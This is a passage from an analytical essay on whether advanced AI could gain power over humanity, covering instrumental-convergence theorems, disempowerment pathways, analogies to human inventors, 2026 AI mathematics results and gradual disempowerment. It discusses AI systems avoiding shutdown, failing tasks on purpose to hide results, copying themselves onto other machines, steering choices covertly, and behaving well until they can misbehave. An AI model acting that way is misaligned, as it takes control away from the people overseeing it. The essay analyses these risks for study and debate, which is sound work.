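Thorstad also objects to Turner and colleagues' theorems on several grounds. Even if they show that most goals give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity. The theorems also depend on counting outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where a system can do things like count sheep but can never leave. There are now more outcomes inside Dreamland than outside, so by the same reasoning most goals favour going there. One could answer that a sensible system would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what the system would do. This is a serious problem for using the theorems to predict how real systems behave.

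Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, designers do not give AI systems random goals.

Tarsney, answering an earlier paper by Thorstad, uses random goals only to represent complete ignorance about a system's goals. He says the case for catastrophe also needs a separate argument that training will not reliably remove the tendency to seek power. He is unsure how hard removing it will be, but says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

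Thorstad may also be asking for a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs. Thorstad's claim is about a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. A few such systems could still be dangerous, just as banks need safes even though most people would never rob one. But a few bank robbers do not bring down a country, because far more people are ready to stop them. Similarly, if only a few AI systems sought power, they would have to overcome both humanity and all the other systems, and Carlsmith does not assume that they could.

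### Three ways for humans to lose power

Even if AI systems gained a great deal of power, humans would not necessarily lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one side's gain is always another's loss. This argument uses "power" in two senses. When one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other person does lose by it. But instrumental convergence is about power-to, the ability to do things, which can grow for everyone at once. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients who recover may also be able to do more.

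Bales therefore asks how AI systems with a great deal of power-to might come to disempower humans, and distinguishes three results:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. They might want it because human labour is useful or because humans could switch them off.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because AI systems have taken the land, energy and materials they need.
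- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

People could lose their say in most of what civilisation does without being incapacitated. Bales imagines humans keeping the Earth and living well on it while AI systems run the rest of the Milky Way.

Domination may require AI systems of a particular strength. Systems that are too weak cannot control people, and much stronger ones may have little reason to, because they may not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. AI systems might also prefer trade to force, as countries often do, because force invites retaliation. Incapacitation does not require strength in this middle range, since a very strong system could take what people need without wanting to control them.

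Much then depends on how far the systems' goals extend. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute would gain little from great power, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more. If some systems are much more capable than humans and have such unlimited goals, Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems will not seek power without limit.

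### Developing a technology and controlling it

Bales lists "developing and controlling technologies" that serve many purposes, such as computing and energy generation, as one way to acquire power. By this standard, which requires control as well as development, BASF gained power from the ammonia process, and Haber, who soon lost control of it, gained much less. Nobel both developed and controlled dynamite while his patents lasted.

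The technology also has to serve many purposes. Even complete control of the polio vaccine would not have helped Salk with most goals other than preventing polio, unless he was willing to bargain with it.

An inventor who loses control over how a technology is used can usually still use it. Nobel could have kept blasting rock with dynamite after his patents expired, as could everyone else. The inventor keeps this kind of power-to even when others have it too, as does the researcher who cures cancer. But losing control over use would be serious for anyone attempting a takeover, because a weapon is much less of an advantage when one's opponents also have it, as Haber warned the German high command about mustard gas.

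Inventors who lost control are therefore poor evidence that inventing things brings the kind of power a takeover would need. They are also poor evidence that an AI system could never get power this way, because most of them lost control by having to share their inventions with investors, manufacturers, customers or generals, which an AI system might not need to do. Carlsmith lists better technology among the ways an AI system might gain power, but notes that research can take laboratories, workers and time, and that people may notice a large project. He also thinks automated factories would be much easier for a system to control than ones that depend on human workers. An AI system that had to hand its designs to an army would be much like Haber at Ypres, who could prepare the gas but could not move the reserves. If it could make and use its inventions without human help, it would depend on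 people even less than BASF did.

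## The dispute over whether genius brings power, 2015 to 2026

An AI system that could not build its own inventions would need people to do what it asked, and sceptics doubt that intelligence alone would persuade them. In January 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. In a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski answered people who shared their fears about AI. The text, *Superintelligence* (2016), is on his blog, Idle Words.

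### Cats, emus and castaways

Cegłowski imagines Hawking trying to put his cat in a carrier. Hawking could study feline psychology for years and still be unable to make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski expects listeners to object that Hawking was severely disabled, and he replies that a new AI would be in a similar position, because it would sit on a server and have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but he would have been using strength rather than intelligence.

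Hawking could also have asked someone else to put the cat in the carrier. An AI on a server could likewise ask people for help, or pay them, so its power would depend a good deal on whether they agreed.

Cegłowski's next example is from 1932, when Australian soldiers took machine guns into the wheat country of Western Australia to kill emus that were ruining the crop. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up. Cegłowski counts this as a victory for the emus, but it did not last. The authorities went back to paying bounties, and hunters claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The more intelligent side can still win after its first plan fails badly if it has the chance to try another.

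Cegłowski's best argument comes from *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. One of them, the Professor, can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Similarly, he says, Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island, because much of what looks like one person's intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation.

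Grace developed this idea in 2022 by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. He can do this because other people made, saved and shared discoveries, and because banks and telephones let strangers work together. Grace also noted that the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even though it had hired the mathematician John von Neumann.

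Grace therefore does not expect a system slightly cleverer than one person to outdo a society. Society and the system's owners would get most of the benefit of its work, much as Nordhaus estimated that customers get most of the benefit of human innovation. She allows that the system might divert a little of that benefit to itself. For example, a system that writes advertisements might slip in wording that also served its own goals.

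Grace thinks humans became powerful through their ability to absorb what humanity has written down and to coordinate with one another. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at both. Her better reason for hope is that people can decline to give AI systems rights, property or positions of trust.

She also cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One reply is that humans are all so similar in intelligence that such comparisons reveal little. Grace answers that people differ enormously at some mental skills. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference (D) between two players' ratings:

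Weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

When D is 2,000, this comes to 1/100,001, so the weaker player could expect to win about one game in 100,000. Yet chess champions do not run countries, which may be unsurprising because chess is a narrow skill and nobody has measured a gap of that size in general ability.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, gives a different reason for doubt in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, though he says his confidence is low. He thinks most problems are either so easy that extra intelligence adds nothing or so hard that no amount of it helps. One problem he considers impossible is persuading Xi Jinping to resign and play American football. Social problems also get harder quickly as more people are involved. Doubling a party from three guests to six raises the number of pairs from three to fifteen.

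A program can master chess by playing itself because the practice game is identical to the real one, but it cannot practise taking over the world this way. It would need a model of world politics, and it could test that model only by experimenting on real countries. A system that fooled a few engineers would then face harder opponents at every step, perhaps including other AI systems. One of Hanania's readers replied that a system might not need to fool anyone if it could make a scientific discovery that let it win by force.

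*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, cites Vladimir Putin as an isolated mastermind who did not get his way. He planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret, without good information about how Ukrainians would respond. He is an odd example for the sceptics, because he already had about as much authority as one person can have, and his failure suggests that authority without understanding also achieves little.

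### How many pieces each player starts with

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people who make these arguments have the wrong idea of intelligence. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that films portray it as knowing science facts and being bad at romance. They define it by the work it does, which is predicting the world and steering it towards particular outcomes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, gives two examples that don't work much like a brain: the stock market, which predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers towards checkmate.

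Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that making an AI more capable will improve its predictions but not its goals. Two excellent forecasters will make similar forecasts because they are predicting the same world, but generals who are equally good at their jobs may be trying to bring about opposite results.

By their definition, Haber was brilliant at steering chemical reactions but fairly poor at steering generals. His career would then show that he lacked part of intelligence, not that intelligence is useless for gaining power. But this comes close to making it true by definition that intelligence brings power. Patel ran into this problem in the conversation that prompted his essay of 16 May 2026, after he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would then be the most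 intelligent people alive, and Patel added that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

The supplement's chess example contains a partial answer, since Magnus Carlsen's skill shows in his ability to win with fewer pieces. Stalin had a party, an army and a secret police, so his victories are weaker evidence of intelligence than the same victories would have been for a man without them. Comparing two people's intelligence means imagining them with equal starting resources, but any prediction of who will win must also account for the resources they actually have. The disagreement is then about how large a disadvantage in resources intelligence can overcome, which chess players can measure in their game but nobody knows for politics.

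The online essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes the missing pieces as keys. A rich man is powerful because banks respond to his password and signature, and a president is powerful because officials respond to orders from whoever holds the office. The essay calls this "keyholder power". A clever outsider is more like a hacker, who can sometimes get through a lock without the key. People who already hold keys find it much easier to get more, so a person's power tends to grow roughly in proportion to how much they already have.

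Grace asks why anyone should expect greater intelligence to overcome such a head start. Suppose David has $1 million, which grows by 10 per cent a year, and Charlotte has $1,000, which she is clever enough to double every year. She overtakes him in the twelfth year. If her money grows by only 12 per cent a year, she needs nearly four centuries. So a moderate advantage in intelligence may make little difference within a human lifetime, while a very large one could outweigh almost any head start if nobody stops her first.

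According to the essay, probably no individual has ever gained power as suddenly as people fear AI might. Napoleon rose from artillery captain in 1793 to ruler of France in 1799, but he did it by taking command of existing armies. The essay also suggests that world leaders may underestimate the danger because they know how hard such jumps are for people, and that self-taught outsiders may overestimate it because they like to think talent is enough.

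### Trevithick, and a thousand copies

To illustrate his claim that power comes from authority and trust, Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, the Cornish engineer who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine. Trevithick died penniless in 1833 and was buried in an unmarked grave. Yet Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that intelligence is only modestly related to an individual's income but strongly related to the wealth of nations. This comparison is less convincing than the Trevithick example, because rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores.

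The steam engineer James Watt did much better than Trevithick and died rich, but he had a wealthy partner in Matthew Boulton, and in 1775 Parliament extended his patent to 1800. This supports Patel, since Watt's advantage lay at least partly in his allies. Angela Merkel's career also supports Patel. She was a physicist who led Germany for sixteen years, after fifteen years of rising through party politics.

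Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. He does not expect one AI to outthink the world. Several readers replied that the difference may be small. The commenter who imagined thousands of cooperating copies of one system argued that human groups need to combine people with different talents, so power goes to whoever is best at directing the others, and that copies with shared goals would not have this problem. Other readers added that a single AI is already a kind of collective, because it can copy itself and pass on its memories, and that AI systems can communicate with one another more easily than with humans. One reader imagined an election in which only one candidate could talk to every voter individually.

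In 1939 Szilard needed several independent laboratories to keep their neutron research secret, and Joliot refused. A thousand copies of an AI with the same goal might keep a secret much more easily. But the copies would not necessarily share a goal. If each were trying to complete a different task, they might compete for the same computers. People who caught one copy misbehaving would also have good reason to suspect the rest.

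The replies explain how AI systems might come to trust one another, but that trust is only part of what Patel says power requires. A police force has no more reason to obey a thousand copies than to obey one. The copies would be an exceptionally good staff, but they would still have to win a position of authority or be given one.

### What inventors can show

Inventions may offer a way round this difficulty. Haber held no political office when he worked out how to make ammonia, and he did not have to win over the world's farmers. The process spread because manufacturers wanted to sell fertiliser and farmers wanted to buy it, and it now helps feed almost half of humanity. A mind with little power can therefore change the lives of billions of people who never agreed to follow it. A system that made one such discovery a month might change the world faster than any government, even if it had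 no authority.

This is a good argument that a mind without political power could still do harm, but it doesn't show that such a mind would get what it wanted. Other people spread an invention for their own reasons, so the inventor needs no authority over them but also can't choose what they do with it. When Szilard wanted something that others did not already want, such as secrecy in 1939 or a warning to Japan in 1945, understanding physics better than they did helped him very little.

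Inventors can still steer a little by choosing what to offer. Suppose a customer would be equally happy with any of ten designs, and each design's value to an AI system is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of the ten will be worth 10/11 on average, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a single design. Human inventors seldom have ten equally good designs, but a prolific AI system might, and its choice would look innocent because the customer got what they ordered. This is a larger version of Grace's doctored advertisement. It works only within the range of things customers will accept, which seriously limits a system with a goal people would hate.

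### Limits that an AI might not share

Human inventors also had limits that have nothing to do with how inventions spread, and an AI might escape some of them.

Inventors can die before the effects of their work appear. Thomas Midgley had been dead for thirty years when two chemists worked out what CFCs were doing to the ozone layer. An AI system could still be running when the effects of its work appeared, and could respond to them, although developers retire their models and a successor might not share the old one's goals. An AI system could also think faster than a human inventor. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days. The transistor figure exaggerates the difference,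 because a system may need a vast number of switches to produce one thought.

Most inventors depended on governments and companies to make things for them. An AI system that writes software can use it immediately, without a factory. But the system depends on a company more than Haber did, because it runs on computers that its developer or a supplier controls. Haber was able to resign and leave Germany in 1933. To leave, an AI system would have to copy itself onto someone else's machines and keep the copy running there.

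The largest difference may be in how much control the maker keeps over users. Once a customer took away a stick of dynamite, Nobel had no further part in what happened to it. A company that sells access to a model keeps the model, which takes part in the work each time a customer uses it. Such a system could in principle help one person and secretly give worse advice to another. At present, the developer's more obvious control is over who gets access. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI offers free access to 100,000 researchers at academic institutions that it selects, and it could presumably withdraw the offer. Neither the company nor the model has much control over a finished proof or program once users have their own copy.

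Many clever people also do not want to rule. Cegłowski says that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. In 1952 the Israeli government offered Einstein the presidency, a mainly ceremonial post, and he declined because he thought he lacked the aptitude and experience to deal with people. So his lack of power is weak evidence about what someone as intelligent could do if they wanted power. But Szilard badly wanted to influence the American government in 1945 and failed. An AI system that wanted power might also fail to get it.

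### Who decided what to do with the proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems began making important discoveries themselves, at least in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow barely faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he expected. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling the solution "an outstanding achievement".

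On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs. Nobody can read the proof in the ordinary way, and Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans reached more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

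Fukuyama passed on a suggestion that language models lack the speculative insight that true discovery requires, which is now very hard to believe. Grace's argument about shared knowledge holds up better, partly because she noted an exception to it in 2022. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, then humanity as a whole cannot solve a ten either. The first system to solve a ten would be only a little better than the best person, but it could solve problems that all people together could not.

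OpenAI had published its largest collection, of 722 papers, on 6 October. The company sorted them into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The model solved 63 per cent of those 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, so a single copy running continuously could have produced all 372 in under seven weeks, not counting time spent on the problems it failed to solve. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026)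 that one result, a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", would have won a human an instant Fields Medal.

People decided what happened to these discoveries. OpenAI chose the problems and the publication date. It released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model had on the rest. Alpöge put the Riemann proof on his own website instead of submitting it to a journal.

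Mathematicians outside the companies had little say. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics says that nobody in the field had asked for the work. It adds that OpenAI has relied for legitimacy on the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose first statement opened by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. The association is hardly neutral, since it wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, but it has a point when it calls the release "a demonstration of power". It meant the company's power. The model had found the proofs, and OpenAI could have kept all of them secret.

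The models therefore seem to have had less control than most human inventors. Szilard, for example, could file a secret patent. If OpenAI's model had preferred to keep a proof hidden, its only obvious option would have been to fail on purpose. There is no evidence that it did, but a deliberate failure would have been very hard to spot among the more than 3,600 problems it left unsolved.

Even a successful refusal might have delayed a result only briefly, because AI developers have rivals, as Haber and Szilard did. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November.

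These cases are good evidence that making a great discovery does not in itself give an AI system power over how people use the discovery. They are much weaker evidence about a system that is trying to gain power, because nothing suggests that these models were, and a theorem about prime numbers would have been little help to them if they had been. Mathematics is also unusually safe for the people in charge, who could accept the Riemann proof without trusting Claude because other programs had checked it. They could not check a new drug or a plan for a power grid as completely before using it.

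Yudkowsky was more worried by how the model had become so good at mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that the same methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows what the production line can do. His view of the methods is plausible for software, where a system can make thousands of attempts and a computer can measure the results. It is less plausible for the political problems that Hanania had in mind, since nobody can practise seizing power thousands of times in a real country. Persuasion lies in between, because a system that talks to millions of people can try different arguments and see which work.

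## AI developers and harm that nobody aimed at, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI could have kept its model's proofs secret in 2026 because it controlled the model. The scientists whose research made such models possible had no comparable control over what companies built from their work. Geoffrey Hinton, the best known of them, has warned about the results since 2023.

### What Hinton regrets

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, has worked since the 1980s on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. The claim comes from a *New York Times* interview, but The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes the original sentence, in which the newspaper paraphrased him as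 saying only that a part of him regretted it. In his own words, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

In December 2024, shortly before receiving a Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton clarified that he felt no guilty regret, meaning the regret of someone who knew at the time that they were doing wrong. According to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but he now expected superintelligence sooner than he once had and wished he had thought about safety earlier. Sun (2025) reports that a year later he said he had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks. In January 2026 he told the BBC he was "very sad" to have put his life into something so dangerous while people failed to take the dangers seriously. NDTV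 presented this as regret for the technology, but he was also criticizing other people's response to it.

Fortune (2024) compared Hinton to Alfred Nobel, repeating the doubtful story that Nobel founded his prizes out of distress about his legacy. Einstein is a closer comparison, because he regretted acting on a mistaken belief about Germany, just as Hinton wishes he had known how quickly AI would improve. Neither man thought he had acted badly given what he knew at the time.

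Hinton's excuse, that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't, is partly right. Other people had already discovered backpropagation, the method by which most neural networks learn, when he and two colleagues made it famous in 1986. But the journalist Joshua Rothman recalls on WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that for years hardly anyone else thought neural networks would work. Hinton was therefore probably harder to replace than Haber or Szilard, and without him modern AI might have arrived some years later.

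Hinton now has fame but no authority over AI, much like Einstein after 1945. In September 2026 he spoke at a briefing for American senators. Ma (2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*) reports his worry that a system might develop goals of its own that gave it a reason to get rid of people, even if nobody meant any harm. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he said that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity and that he wanted to slow its development (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He was glad that Anthropic warned people about its own technology, but he was not persuaded by its argument that it should carry on because China might otherwise get there first. That argument is close to the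 excuse he had consoled himself with in 2023.

### Hosted models and published weights

The companies that make AI models have more control than Hinton, though how much depends on how they release their models. A language model consists largely of weights, a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model responds well. A company can host the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls and letting customers send requests, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

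The maker of a hosted model can monitor what people ask for, block a customer, change the model overnight or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. People complained, and the company withdrew the update within days.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not remove the copies on people's own machines. Anyone with the weights can also often remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further. The weights are a finished product that needs only suitable computers to run, so downloaders do not need the unwritten know-how that Harry Collins found among laser builders.

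Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it, and its users need not worry that a company will read their requests or cut them off. Hosting the model instead has security limits, because monitoring can miss misuse and a thief who copies the weights can use them about as freely as someone who downloaded them legally. Hosting also gives a company no control over its rivals' models.

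### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Unlike Szilard in 1939, Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to restrict access to its own work.

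The decision gained only limited time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. If other developers stayed on the trend, one of them would match its ability to exploit flaws in about seven months, whatever Anthropic did.

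Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use sooner than that, on 9 June. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Few earlier inventors had this kind of control. A dynamite seller, for example, could not substitute a weaker explosive when he saw how a customer was about to use it. Attacks that never happened leave no record, so nobody can say how many the restrictions prevented.

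### Claude and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, uses AI to help identify targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

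The part AI played at Minab is much less certain. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Even if the press reports are all accurate, they do not show that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

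In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision about a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). His answer is evidence that a company can know little about how its model is used once another company has built it into a system for an army, whereas Haber stood near the front at Ypres and saw the gas released. Amodei's answer is not evidence that Claude was involved.

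It is also unclear how meaningful a human decision is at that speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, and they may have studied some targets for months beforehand, so the figure does not prove that anyone approved a strike carelessly. But an officer with a long queue of recommendations has a strong reason to trust them.

### Getting what one can measure

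Nobody has suggested that Claude wanted to hit a school. Some researchers think AI could do much greater harm, also without intending to, through many people's decisions to rely on it. On this view, AI could have an enormous and dangerous influence without any system having goal-directed power, if people gradually lost their own power to change course.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, sets out two scenarios. The first describes how AI could cause harm that nobody intended because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning improves a system by trying huge numbers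 of possibilities and keeping what scores well, so it will help most with goals that someone can score.

People will use measurements as stand-ins for what they want, and the measurements will slowly stop matching it. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime may find that the easiest method is to discourage people from reporting it. Companies may increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers may make investors feel that their money is changing the world when it isn't.

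Christiano expects people to notice these problems at first and choose better measures. The flattering version of ChatGPT is a small example. People soon noticed that pleasing answers were not always good ones, and OpenAI said afterwards that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Christiano expects such repairs to get harder as the systems become more complex, until people need AI to find the faults and have to judge that AI by something measurable too.

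There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really will get richer for a while, and the abuses will look much like existing lobbying and corruption. A country that slows down may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. The process could still leave human intentions with little effect on where society goes.

Christiano's second scenario is closer to a conventional takeover. Training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only until they can get away with misbehaving. He warns that the two scenarios could combine, because a society that depends on machines it does not understand would struggle to resist such systems.

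### Gradual disempowerment

In Christiano's first scenario, AI systems pursue crude substitutes for what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if every system did exactly what its user asked. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions could not work without people, a dependence that AI could remove.

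Most customers have money to spend because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI may be able to do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. If it can, firms that require people to check every decision will lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. Young people will have less reason to train for work they expect machines to do, so employers will rely on machines sooner.

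This could look like prosperity for a long time. Suppose people's income starts at 60 per cent of the economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the economy grows by 10 per cent. After thirty years people are about 80 per cent richer, but their share has fallen to about 6 per cent, and businesses have far less reason to care what they want. Wages may be misleading too. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

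Ideas have always needed people to spread them. Harmful ideas can last for centuries, but one that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what is published, an idea could spread because it suits those systems, and harm to people would do less to stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues offer as an early example Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is a good example of a pattern passing from one model to another, but weaker evidence that culture can continue without people, because it spread largely through users who found it funny or alarming.

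Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police sometimes refuse. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines for surveillance and policing could ignore its citizens. They might still vote while AI systems drafted laws too complicated for voters, or even politicians, to understand.

Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest comparison, and many of their governments largely ignore what their citizens want. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one despite its great oil wealth. Its government still taxes its people and needs their work. So strong institutions can survive one new source of income, but Norway's example doesn't settle whether they would survive if the government no longer needed its citizens for anything.

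Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society may not be able to repair the others. If the government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, for example, people would come to depend on the government just as it was ceasing to depend on them. Companies that profited from AI could also spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did. A problem that nobody planned can therefore still be hard to contain, because the people who profit from it can work to protect it. The makers of leaded petrol, for instance, defended their product and kept it on sale for decades.

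### Whether good advisers would help

Critics have objected that if AI systems really did what their users wanted, people could ask them for help with this problem too. A faithful AI adviser could warn a voter that a new law would reduce her say, or tell members of a pension fund that a company they owned was working against them. Millions of such advisers would surely notice the drift and could help people organise to correct it.

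This seems a good answer to Christiano's first scenario, his picture of what happens if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users want. It answers Kulveit and colleagues less completely. Their suggestions include AI delegates that speak for people's interests, but they do not think making each system faithful to its user is enough. A factory owner may understand the danger perfectly and still go bankrupt if she keeps her workers while her competitors replace theirs. Two countries in an arms race could each have an honest and brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to trust each other.

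Much depends on whether better advice for everybody makes shared problems easier to solve. It might, because good advisers could design agreements and check whether people were keeping them, but they could also help each side find loopholes. A warning is most useful while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, because people can then strike or refuse to pay taxes.

Delegating work to AI would be much harder to reverse later, which is the Collingridge dilemma on a very large scale. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from going back.

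The prediction also assumes that AI keeps improving while all this happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several accounts of gradual disempowerment for making the same assumption. The criticism is reasonable because AI needs chip factories, power stations and paying customers. A society with failing institutions might not sustain them, and AI might stall before people had lost everything.

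### How this differs from a takeover

In gradual disempowerment, people choose to hand over work to AI systems because each handover benefits them. In a takeover, AI systems instead pursue their own goals and seize power from people who would stop them if they could. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual disempowerment as unintentional, with many participants and no single defining event. The results may still be similar to those of a takeover. In Bales's terms, people would first be disenfranchised, and could then be incapacitated if they could no longer afford what they needed to live.

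Someone worried about a takeover would look for a system that lies to its testers, copies itself to other computers or resists being switched off. Gradual disempowerment would show up in statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major business decisions AI systems make, how much popular entertainment they produce and how complicated laws have become. A lying system is alarming on its own, but these figures are harder to act on. Most of them would also rise if AI were simply useful, and nobody knows what share of business decisions made by AI would be too high.

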